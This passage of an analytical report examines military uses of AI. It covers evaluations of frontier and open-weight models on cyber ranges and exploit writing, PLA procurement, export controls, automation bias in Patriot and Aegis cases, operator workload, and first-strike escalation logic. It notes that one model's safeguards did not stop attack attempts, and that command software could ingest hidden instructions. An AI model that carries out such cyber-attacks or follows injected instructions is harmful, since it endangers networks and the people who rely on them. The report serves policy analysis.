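AISI warned that its comparison might not hold after the large advances of April 2026. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, is an early test of this. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI tested it jointly, and it finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts (CAISI, 2026). Mythos Preview first did so only about three months earlier, but ten attempts are too few to tell a 10 percent success rate from a 30 percent one. The average distance through the range is more informative. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, about the same as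 a closed model from February, so on this measure it was about five months behind. The best American models averaged step 28.5.

The difference was much larger in exploit writing, where the strongest American models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average and Kimi K3 did so in none. A rival with Kimi K3 would therefore be fairly capable against poorly defended networks but much weaker against hardened software. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack.

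If the 4-to-7-month gap holds for GPT-6 Astra, counting from September, open-weight models of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. AISI also says this could happen in 2027, according to Fakti.bg. The comparison covers only published models. A Chinese laboratory could have a stronger private model that the PLA could use.

### What Chinese doctrine and procurement reveal

Chinese doctrine gives the PLA a clear use for these tools. Probasco and colleagues describe "system destruction warfare", which the Pentagon considers China's main theory of how to fight. It calls for paralysing an opponent by striking the critical points of its military system, such as communications networks, sensors and command posts, instead of wearing down its forces one unit at a time. Under a related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, the PLA would use AI to find the weak points. A force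 that depends on a few shared links and platforms, as partly crewed systems often do, is the kind of target this approach is designed for.

The procurement requests fit the doctrine. Many were for ways to detect American ships and submarines, and others were for ways to counter US space systems. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The requests show which capabilities the army wants, but not whether it has them. Most of the projects had small budgets and schedules of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons. They also could not see classified purchases, which may include the most advanced work.

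The PLA's interest in DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight language models, is well documented but hard to measure. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes procurement documents that show the PLA adopting DeepSeek's models, and reports that PLA experts want to use them throughout command, communications and surveillance. Reuters reviewed procurement notices and patents and found that organisations connected to the PLA were seeking and using Huawei's Chinese-made chips, but it could not verify all the tenders (Taipei Times, 2025). Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have also used DeepSeek to generate military simulations (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, *Code, Command, and Conflict*, 2025), but this does not show that such a system would work in a headquarters under attack.

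The requests also reflect weaknesses that the PLA sees in itself. Probasco and colleagues explain that it regards decision-support software partly as a way to make up for shortcomings in its officer corps. China's large state defence companies have struggled to develop the necessary technology, so the PLA has turned to commercial firms. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that newer suppliers without traditional defence ties won 764 contracts in one data set of AI contracts, more than either of the other two groups. State-owned companies still lead this procurement overall, and smaller firms still face barriers.

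### Would access be decisive?

The argument that advanced AI would be decisive depends mainly on the number and timing of attacks. A rival could attack hundreds of networks in the first hours of a war, when losing command and control for a day might hurt its opponent most. At $168 per run, attacking 100 networks once each would cost $16,800. Even if each attack had only a 5 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be more than 99 percent. The possibility of such attacks could also give each side a reason to strike early.

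However, getting into one network out of 100 does not paralyse a force unless that network controls the others. If the network holds only a supply unit's records, the breach causes problems but the force can still fight. The calculation is therefore a better reason to separate networks than to expect defeat.

Defenders can use the same models, and they have the advantage of access to their own source code. Suppose a system has 50 flaws, and the defender's AI and the attacker's can each find 90 percent of them. If they find flaws independently, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. But if both use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a defender who searches first will have removed most of what the attacker could find. If they find exactly the same flaws, the attacker will find none. Real results will fall somewhere between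 these cases.

The lead of closed models over open ones gives defenders time to look for flaws before attackers do. OpenAI is initially limiting GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers before expanding access for defensive work. But a flaw remains dangerous until somebody installs the fix, so a six-month lead is nearly useless to a force that needs a year to update its software.

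Turning a good model into a military capability is also slow. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) draws on interviews and his experience as an Army aviation officer. He identifies obstacles including bureaucracy, weak industry and the need to change training and doctrine. He concludes that a major war would reduce most of these obstacles but not all, and that by then it might be too late. His study concerns American forces, so it is only indirect evidence about China. The PLA's short experimental contracts may help it learn faster, but its reliance on new suppliers could make the results harder to combine into a working system.

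Steckler also points out that the United States would need alternatives to Chinese components to produce autonomous drones in very large numbers, and that these alternatives do not yet exist. China's manufacturing may therefore give it a greater advantage in a long war than access to any particular AI model.

Finally, a rival that adopts AI acquires the same dependencies. A system that controls 80 aircraft over 200 miles needs links that an opponent can jam. Software that collects public news and social media, as several PLA requests specify, will also collect false reports and hidden instructions. If the PLA uses DeepSeek throughout its command system, one weakness in the model could affect many functions at once, which would be a common-cause failure. DeepSeek's published weights also let American researchers download its models and practise attacks on them. And if the software is meant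 to compensate for officers' inexperience, those officers may find it especially hard to cope when the software fails.

Advanced AI is unlikely to decide a war by itself against an opponent that separates its networks, installs fixes quickly and can work without its main software. It could badly damage an opponent that does none of these things, particularly early in a war. The NCSC's advice to organisations is consistent with this, since most of it consists of familiar measures such as removing unnecessary internet access, monitoring constantly and keeping tested backups.

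### Export controls and the security of weights

Supporters of export controls want to limit China's access to advanced American chips and the equipment for making them. Probasco and colleagues found evidence that the PLA was seeking American-designed chips and using Chinese language models trained on such chips. They conclude that relaxing controls would help China build AI for command and targeting. Two of them, McFaul and Bresnick, made the same case in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* in April 2026, as a US House committee prepared to discuss a package of tighter restrictions.

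Opponents of export controls can argue that they encourage China to build its own chip industry. Beijing has publicly pressed companies to use Chinese technology, and the PLA's use of Huawei chips is consistent with that. Controls also reduce American companies' sales, and smugglers can get round them. Many military tasks, such as recognising vehicles in a drone's video, need far less computing than a leading language model.

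Controls on chips can delay a rival's next model and restrict large-scale use, but they will do little to stop selected cyber-attacks with a model it already has. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips for months, while using a finished model for a small number of attacks takes very little computing. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy processed 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, for $168. Even if a chip shortage made computing ten times as expensive, 1,000 such runs would cost less than $2 million.

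The narrowing of the gap from 6–10 months to 4–7 months is weak evidence that controls have failed. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them, and distillation or better training methods could also have reduced it.

Tighter security for model weights has the narrower purpose of preventing theft. A theft would immediately eliminate the gap for the stolen model, and the developer could never recall the copy or monitor its use. The burden falls mainly on a few companies, whose researchers would have to work with more restrictions and slower access. If open-weight models catch up within about half a year, the protection for each model is short-lived. But a force that installs software fixes promptly can complete several rounds in that time, and the measures that protect one model will also protect its successor.

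Securing model weights is better justified than broad chip controls, at least for preventing cyber-attacks. Its benefits don't depend on predicting how fast China's chip industry will grow, and it doesn't restrict ordinary trade. Neither policy can take back open-weight models that a rival has already downloaded.

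## Operators and commanders when automation fails

When a radio link, a targeting platform or an AI model fails, the usual backup is a person. A pilot takes the controls, an analyst looks at the image again, or a company commander carries on without headquarters. That person has to be alert, still have the necessary skills, understand what the machine was doing and have enough time to act, and automation can undermine all of these.

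### Why the backup may not be ready

Much of the evidence comes from Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In its semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator approves. In its automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with such systems. After Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, an Army general asked how crews could be vigilant at the right time when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect this of operators, because nobody can watch a machine closely for long periods in which nothing unusual happens.

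Skills also fade when people stop using them. Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air had atrophied, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley adds that the Army moves people to other jobs before they become truly proficient.

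An operator who takes over must also work out what the machine was doing. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) describes how the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Navy's review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators skilled with older equipment.

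Decision-support software can be even harder to follow because, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, it may combine several steps of analysis into one recommendation. A staff officer who sees only a ranked list of targets cannot tell whether an error came from an intercepted message, a satellite image or the ranking itself. If the software does this analysis every day, the officer may also lose the ability to do it unaided.

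### How many vehicles one operator can manage

Even an alert and skilled operator can run out of time when several vehicles need help at once. Engineers use the term fan-out for the number of vehicles that one person can manage:

vehicles per operator = (time a vehicle can be left alone / time each intervention takes) + 1

Suppose an uncrewed boat can run for 120 seconds before it needs attention, and each intervention takes 20 seconds. While one boat runs alone, the operator has time to help six others, so one operator can handle 120/20 + 1 = 7 boats. If interference makes the boats' positions uncertain and their software alerts the operator after only 30 seconds, that number falls to 30/20 + 1 = 2.5.

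When automation fails, an operator assigned seven boats still has to control all seven, and helping each of them once takes 140 seconds. In that time, each boat gets 20 seconds of attention, runs properly for 30 seconds and then waits for 90. On average, 4.5 of the seven boats are waiting, and each does whatever its designers programmed it to do without instructions. To avoid these waits, a fleet of 70 boats would need 28 operators instead of 10, and the force cannot train another 18 during an attack.

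The formula is optimistic even in normal conditions because it assumes that requests never overlap. If both times vary randomly around the same averages (following an exponential distribution), about 1.3 of the seven boats are waiting at any moment, even without interference. A jammer that affects all seven boats at once may also make them request help simultaneously, leaving the last to wait two minutes. Poor video can also slow each intervention. If an intervention takes 40 seconds instead of 20, the number of boats one operator can control under jamming drops to 1.75, so one operator cannot fully control even two.

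Better software can let each boat run alone for longer, so one operator can handle more boats. But the operator then checks each boat less often and knows less about its situation when it needs help. Planners who want to keep control under jamming should base staffing on the number of boats one operator can handle while jammed, or decide beforehand which boats the operator will neglect.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

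On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery's rules allowed it to fire in self-defence. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

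The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited its contact with other units. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had also failed. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause.

Commanders responded by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Hawley describes how this precaution contributed to the next accident. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The two shootings killed three airmen.

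US Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the campaign. They successfully engaged nine ballistic missiles, and the other two targets were friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of engagements were mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the defence secretary, which means there was one mistaken shooting for every 20,500 flights. That low rate was little help to a crew whose screen already showed a threat, because the relevant figure at that point was the share of engagements that were mistakes.

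Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, begins his explanation of the shootings with designers who automated tasks without working out what the operators would still have to do. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training, which was largely rote drills, did not cover this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley warns against blaming operators too much for doing what the Army had taught them.

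Ding puts more weight on software development, arguing that choices by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to the accident risk. The Defense Science Board stresses that the system for identifying friendly aircraft worked very poorly and that air defence units did not share a common picture.

These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. People often cite both shootings as cases of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. This only partly fits the Tornado case, because the crew had little contrary evidence. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, the crew would have been more likely to override the classification if they had had better communications. In the F/A-18 case, the officer did not know, or forgot, that his order would make the system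 fire. A display that clearly showed the effect of "ready" would have helped more than teaching him to be more sceptical of the track.

### Experiments on wrong advice

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of trust in a machine from the effects of missing information and confusing controls. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

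They changed it 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. People therefore seem to rely on AI more when they are slightly familiar with it and less when they know it well.

These rates measure reliance rather than bias, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. The participants also had good reason to take advice, since they did hardly better than guessing. In practice rounds without time pressure, they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5.

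Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. The main comparison covers easier rounds in which the AI disagreed with the person's first answer.

| Result | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
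| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all disagreements | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all disagreements | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Predicted rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first row understates how often bad advice misled people, because its total also counts disagreements in which the AI was right. The last row covers only wrong advice and is adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI, and attitudes toward it.

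Even the cadets' rate of 8.3 percent would matter in a search for rare targets. In the earlier example of a drone that passes over 1,000 objects, an analyst independently checked the model's alerts, and about 77 percent of the approved targets were real. If the analyst instead accepts the model's label in 8.3 percent of cases and judges the rest independently, the share of real targets drops to about 56 percent. At the public's rate of 18.2 percent, it drops to about 43 percent.

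Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain their better results, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice compared with 52 percent for the public. Adjusting for this gap in skill did not remove the difference in results, but the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after several years of news about chatbots.

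The experiment probably understates how strong automation bias would be in a headquarters. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas Maven's users see its boxes on the image from the start. The advice was also wrong in a large share of rounds, while military software may be right for weeks. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which somebody fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to test attention over a long shift.

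### Trusting the machine too little

The cadets rejected correct advice 229 times and followed wrong advice 20 times, so undue rejection was about 11 times as common. Their training and experience may have reduced automation bias, but did not make them noticeably better than the public at accepting good advice. Some of these refusals may reflect confidence in a first answer more than distrust of AI, since the experiment did not separate the two.

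Too little trust in automation can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Ding gives more weight to how the Navy and its contractors developed the software. Both accounts can be right if the system produced correct information but presented it badly.

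A whole organisation can also lose trust in an automated system. After the second Patriot shooting, the Air Force let the batteries fire only with its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to obtain permission, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so the decision caused no losses. In an attack by dozens of missiles at once, which the automatic mode was meant for, operators who insisted on checking each track would be overwhelmed.

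### Senior commanders and local initiative

Networks change the habits of commanders as well as operators. A general who receives live video from every platoon can direct a single squad, and may see more than the lieutenant on the spot. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), a theoretical article about the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, discusses the prospect of such "tactical generals". It argues that junior leaders' initiative and flexibility will matter more as forces adopt AI.

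Mission command depends on junior leaders who have practised acting on a commander's intent, and they lose that practice when a general makes their decisions for them. The loss may go unnoticed while the network is working. Russian command posts that had directed troops over live video discovered the problem when they lost Starlink.

Letting juniors practise making decisions means accepting slightly worse decisions while the link to headquarters is up in exchange for better ones when it is down. Suppose, as an invented example, that headquarters makes a good decision 90 percent of the time, a practised junior 75 percent and an unpractised one 50 percent. If headquarters decides everything while the link is up, 90 percent of the unit's decisions are good when it is connected and 50 percent when it is cut off. If juniors make a fifth of the decisions even when connected, the figures are 87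 and 75 percent. Letting juniors practise therefore gives the better overall result if the link is down more than about 11 percent of the time. The threshold would be lower in a real war, because an enemy would try to cut the link when decisions matter most.

Local authority is not enough, however. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had the authority to fire without asking anyone, but it lacked the information to use that authority well. The OODA article also cites a more general problem described by Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents. In a complex system, people close to the problem need to make decisions, but if the system's parts affect one another quickly, somebody also has to coordinate them from the centre. For example, a junior who moves a jammer to protect one platoon may cut off another platoon's drones.

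Supporters of AI can argue that it eases this dilemma because a company commander with a small computer could recognise vehicles, compare routes and draft a plan without a headquarters staff. In exercises, a small staff using Maven matched a far larger targeting cell, which makes this more believable, although that staff worked in a corps headquarters with a full supply of data.

The OODA article counters that AI predictions get worse when data is sparse or unreliable, as it usually is for a unit that has lost contact. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that a system rewarded for following doctrine may perform poorly against an enemy who uses irregular tactics. Both claims rest on argument rather than on trials with isolated units.

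The claim is strongest for tasks whose results the junior can check, such as finding a route on a stored map or identifying a vehicle that a soldier can also see. It is much weaker for judging whether the general would still want the attack after the situation has changed. The junior must make that judgement, and will have had little practice if they have always asked the general or the software.

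### What training can and cannot fix

Automation bias depends partly on how organisations train people and set rules. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and finds that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways.

After 2003 the Army added cases like the two shootings to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found in 2017 that courses had not become much longer, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He doubts that any amount of training can make people reliable monitors of a complex automated system. Kahn and colleagues are more hopeful, but the cadets they studied made short, separate decisions and did not have to watch a screen for hours. Hawley's evidence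 is therefore more relevant to crews on long watches, while the cadet study is more relevant to analysts who check individual targets.

Ordinary training may not show operators how their system fails. If the system errs in 1 percent of cases, an exercise with 20 decisions has an 82 percent chance of containing no errors, so instructors have to insert them. But if the system is wrong half the time in training, operators may learn to reject good advice, which was already the more common mistake in the experiments. A useful exercise would mix correct and incorrect outputs and score operators on both accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice.

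Asking analysts to record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer should also help. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective ways to reduce automation bias make people engage with an output and verify it independently. Explanations from the software reduce the bias less reliably, and they can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or mentally demanding.

Independent checks require staff. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a person to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of targeting. If 1,000 targets a day each need ten minutes of review, one stage takes about 167 working hours, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing them at six stages would take 125 people. A headquarters that had cut its targeting staff to 20 because the software was fast would not have enough people to do these reviews.

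Exercises with the network switched off give junior leaders practice in acting on their commander's intent and show which manual skills have been lost. A good exercise would start without warning in the middle of an operation, because staff who expect an outage will print maps beforehand. It would also include partial failures, such as a map that still loads but has stopped updating, since people may keep trusting a screen that looks normal. Commanders could run the same tasks with and without the network to measure how far performance falls and how long it takes to recover.

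Units that spend a week practising with paper maps have a week less to learn the new software, and senior leaders have to watch juniors make mistakes that the leaders could have prevented. But unless somebody makes them practise, the soldiers at Fort Irwin who kept whiteboard maps may stop once they are comfortable with their tablets.

Training also cannot overcome the fan-out limit. An excellent operator may shorten each intervention from 20 seconds to 15, but this raises the number of vehicles one operator can control under jamming only from 2.5 to 3. To control seven vehicles under jamming, a force needs more operators, or vehicles that can safely be left alone for longer.

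## Disrupted command and the risk of escalation

A government that expects to lose its military command and control networks in the first hours of a war has a reason to attack before its opponent does.

### The capability/vulnerability paradox

Digital networks make a force much stronger, but if the force cannot fight without them and an enemy can easily attack them, both sides have a reason to strike early. Schneider (2016), in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, calls this the capability/vulnerability paradox. The weaker side may see a surprise attack on the networks as its only chance of winning. The stronger side knows this, and may want to destroy the weapons that threaten its networks while it still can.

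One of her examples is the SA-3, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile system. Its advertised chance of destroying a target is 0.5 in the analogue version and between 0.72 and 0.99 in a digital upgrade. The upgrade also adds software and network connections that an enemy can attack. Its operators may not understand the radar well enough to notice false data.

Schneider separates "digitally enabled" forces, which work better with networks, from "digitally dependent" ones, which cannot work without them. An enabled radar station uses target data from elsewhere but can go back to its own radar if the link fails. She considers enabled forces the most stable. In 2016 she thought that few countries, if any, were fully dependent, but the United States was moving in that direction. She adds that a fully dependent force still deters attack in most situations.

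Schneider compares digital dependence to dependence on oil. Engines made armed forces far more effective but left them dependent on fuel, and an American oil embargo that threatened to immobilize Japan's navy weighed heavily in its decision to attack Pearl Harbor. This is evidence that dependence can push a government towards war, though an embargo works over months and a network attack can take minutes. Schneider gives no case of a war that began because of digital dependence.

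In a later article, Schneider argues that more centralisation and reliance on data could increase the danger. War on the Rocks likewise describes large data hubs as tempting targets for a first strike. Chinese doctrine aims to paralyse an opponent's networks, which suggests that at least one major power thinks similarly.

### When striking first looks better

A simple calculation shows how dependence can change a government's choice. Striking first costs it *c_F*, being struck first costs it *c_S*, and peace costs nothing. The government believes that its opponent will attack with probability *p*. If it strikes, it pays *c_F* for certain. If it waits, its expected cost is *p* × *c_S*. Striking first therefore looks better when

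p > c_F / c_S

With invented costs of *c_F* = 40 and *c_S* = 50, the government strikes only if it thinks an attack is more than 80 percent likely. If it then comes to depend on a vulnerable network, the cost of being struck first, *c_S*, might rise to 100. The threshold would then fall to 40 percent, although the opponent has become no more hostile.

The opponent's threshold can fall too. For example, if the opponent would once have lost 80 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, its threshold was 0.8. If a surprise attack on the network would now cripple the other side, the opponent might lose only 40 by striking first, and its threshold would also drop to 0.4. Each government can work out that the other's threshold has fallen, which raises its estimate of *p*.

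### What the calculation leaves out

In the calculation, the losses from striking first and from being struck first are fixed and known. In practice, forces that survive a first strike can retaliate, which increases the attacker's losses, and backups reduce the damage from being struck first. The table starts from the dependent force and changes these assumptions.

| Situation | c_F | c_S | Threshold |
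|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent force | 40 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Enemy forces survive and retaliate | 80 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Backups restore much of the force's command | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Both | 80 | 60 | None: waiting is always better |

*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) uses a fuller model for nuclear crises, in which the incentive to strike first depends on the other side's ability to strike back and on what each side expects the other to do.

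The calculation also leaves out diplomacy. A government that waits can negotiate, give a warning or offer a concession, any of which might lower *p*. It can also gather more information before deciding on a strike, which it could not take back.

Leaders who doubt that a cyber-attack would succeed have less reason to try one. But uncertainty can also lead them to overestimate their own weakness, and because they act on what they believe, a mistaken fear makes them as willing to escalate as a justified one. The Atlantic Council describes a possible future in which AI gives nobody a decisive advantage, but governments believe that it does and interpret routine exercises as cover for a surprise attack.

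### Authority handed over in advance

A commander who expects to lose contact can give subordinates or machines instructions in advance so that they can keep fighting. Nuclear planners have faced the same choice, and a collection of historical analogies from the Carnegie Endowment (2017) has a chapter on advance delegation in nuclear and cyber crises.

The danger is that somebody uses the authority when the government would not want it used. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes how Soviet officers shot down an American aircraft without authorisation from Moscow during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States nearly attacked air-defence sites in Cuba in response.

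The risk of a mistaken shot also grows with the number of machines. If 200 uncrewed boats are allowed to fire when they detect an attack, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance per day of detecting one that isn't there, the chance of at least one mistaken shot during a 30-day crisis is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 45 percent. This assumes the boats' errors are independent, but a shared software fault could make many of them fire at once.

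Schneider similarly warns that network defences designed to attack the source of an intrusion automatically could act as "virtual tripwires". An intruder can also route an attack through computers in a third country, so the automatic counterattack might hit a state that had nothing to do with the intrusion.

The Atlantic Council nevertheless wants NATO members to agree beforehand on what would trigger a response and to delegate command authority in advance, because a fast attack could otherwise paralyse decision-making. This is reasonable for human commanders, who may notice that a situation does not fit the plan, though the Patriot shootings show that crews are much less likely to catch such errors when they have only one minute to decide. Giving machines authority to shoot down incoming missiles is much easier to justify than giving them authority to attack enemy territory.

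Delegation can also make a war harder to stop. If two governments agree a ceasefire, a boat that has lost its link will not receive the order to stop fighting. A time limit on its authority to attack would help, but a limit short enough to protect a ceasefire might also stop the boat from fighting during a long period of jamming.

### An outage that looks like an attack

Complex networks often fail without being attacked. On 8 July 2015, a faulty router grounded 1,200 United Airlines flights, a software problem stopped trading on the New York Stock Exchange for four hours, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s website went down. Schneider notes that none of these failures was malicious. If three military systems failed on the same day during a crisis, it would look very much like the start of a war.

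How alarming an outage should be depends on how often outages happen anyway. Say that in a tense week, commanders think there is a 5 percent chance of an enemy attack today. A real attack would take down their network 90 percent of the time, and ordinary faults do so on 2 percent of days. If the network fails, the probability that an attack has begun is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.70

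That probability is above the dependent force's threshold of 0.4 but below the original 0.8, so the same outage could lead one force to strike and another to wait. If ordinary faults occurred on 10 percent of days, the probability of attack would be only about 32 percent. Each failure is therefore more alarming when the network is very reliable. In a calm period, when the prior chance of attack is 0.1 percent, the outage would raise it to only about 4 percent.

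Finding the cause of a disruption can take far longer than a crisis allows. In December 2026, NATO still did not know who was behind the limits on Ukraine's drones that had begun in October. The Atlantic Council expects the same difficulty with military AI, because a complicated system can fail in ways that look like enemy interference.

A defender can also mistake a deliberate strike for an accident, because the attacker can call it one or claim to have lost control of its machines. The council advises NATO not to move its red lines in response to such claims. This policy would discourage false excuses, but NATO would also treat some real accidents as attacks.

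### Networks that nuclear forces also use

An attack on conventional forces can threaten nuclear ones if both use the same equipment. Early-warning satellites, for instance, detect missile launches whether the warheads are conventional or nuclear. A country might blind such a satellite to help its conventional missiles get past an opponent's defences. The opponent would then also lose part of its warning of a nuclear attack, and could conclude that one was coming.

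*The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, an essay on deterrence, calls this sharing of command networks and sensors the most dangerous feature of current trends. It acknowledges the objection that submarines and hardened silos would still allow retaliation, but argues that deterrence depends on confidence under worst-case assumptions.

The objection is stronger than the essay acknowledges when applied to a deliberate nuclear first strike. If a government would suffer losses of 1,000 from being struck first, and losses of 900 from retaliation if it struck first, then striking first reduces its expected losses only if the probability of being attacked is above 0.9. A partly blinded government is more likely to take smaller steps, such as dispersing its missiles, raising their alert level or delegating authority to launch them. But an opponent may read these steps as preparations for an attack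 and respond in kind.

Russia is the main concern in the European debate. A 2018 article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) describes Russian proposals to strike first, with non-nuclear or limited nuclear weapons, once an attack on vital interests seemed imminent. The Kremlin had apparently rejected these proposals by then, but the article suggests it might change its mind if NATO's strike forces kept outmatching Russian defences. The Atlantic Council reports that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use.

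Separate networks would reduce this danger, but they cost more. Old equipment sometimes provides separation by accident. Schneider points out that American nuclear command still used floppy disks in 2016, and that although government auditors criticised them as nearly obsolete, they made the system less vulnerable to cyber-attack. Sharing does have one possible advantage, since an enemy that knows a satellite carries nuclear warnings may leave it alone, but relying on this in a war would be risky.

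### What experts said about a drone attack

For its March 2026 report, the Atlantic Council asked policy and academic experts at a closed workshop in Washington to consider a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by large numbers of AI-enabled drones. They discussed seven possible responses:

- Diplomatic action and electronic warfare generally came first, often together.
- Conventional strikes, cyber-attacks and directed-energy weapons (lasers and high-power microwaves) formed a second group.
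- Participants saw economic sanctions as a tool for the medium term.
- They thought a nuclear weapon designed to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse was the least likely response and the most escalatory. They agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

The participants concluded that how escalatory an attack was depended on the target, the physical damage and whether people died, and that the use of AI did not in itself make it more escalatory. They regarded enemy troops nearby as more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm. But they thought the speed and opacity of AI could make unintended escalation more likely.

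The workshop gathered opinions and did not measure behaviour. Its ranking also mixes how escalatory a response would be with how much the participants favoured it. The scenario was a drone attack on territory, so the results apply less to an attack on a command network. The council's argument suggests that such an attack could provoke a strong response without killing anybody, because a unit that cannot operate without its AI systems is seriously affected when it loses them.

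Another exercise suggests that governments may hesitate to escalate even after deaths. Res Publica, a Lithuanian website, describes one in which participants were told that a disruption had contributed to an airliner crash that killed civilians from several NATO countries. Most thought vagueness, precedent and political risk would probably prevent the alliance from invoking Article 5, its collective-defence clause. They looked instead for responses short of open conflict.

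### Losing machines and losing people

Lin-Greenberg's experiment provides better evidence on one part of the problem. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three learned that it was an MC-12 whose four crew members had died.

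None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, but all three teams that had lost a crew did. The drone teams proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, a show of force and flights farther from the border. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one participant said. Of the teams that had lost a crew, two planned to hit military facilities, and the third planned to attack any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

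Seven teams is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be due to chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the probability that they would be the three with the crewed aircraft is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent.

The games could not show whether the teams reacted to the deaths or to the attack on a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American military officers, varying whether the pilot of the crewed aircraft died, was captured or was rescued. On average, the officers chose a milder response to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued.

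Real events fit this pattern. Russia took no visible action when Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015, but after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyber-attack, and President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard.

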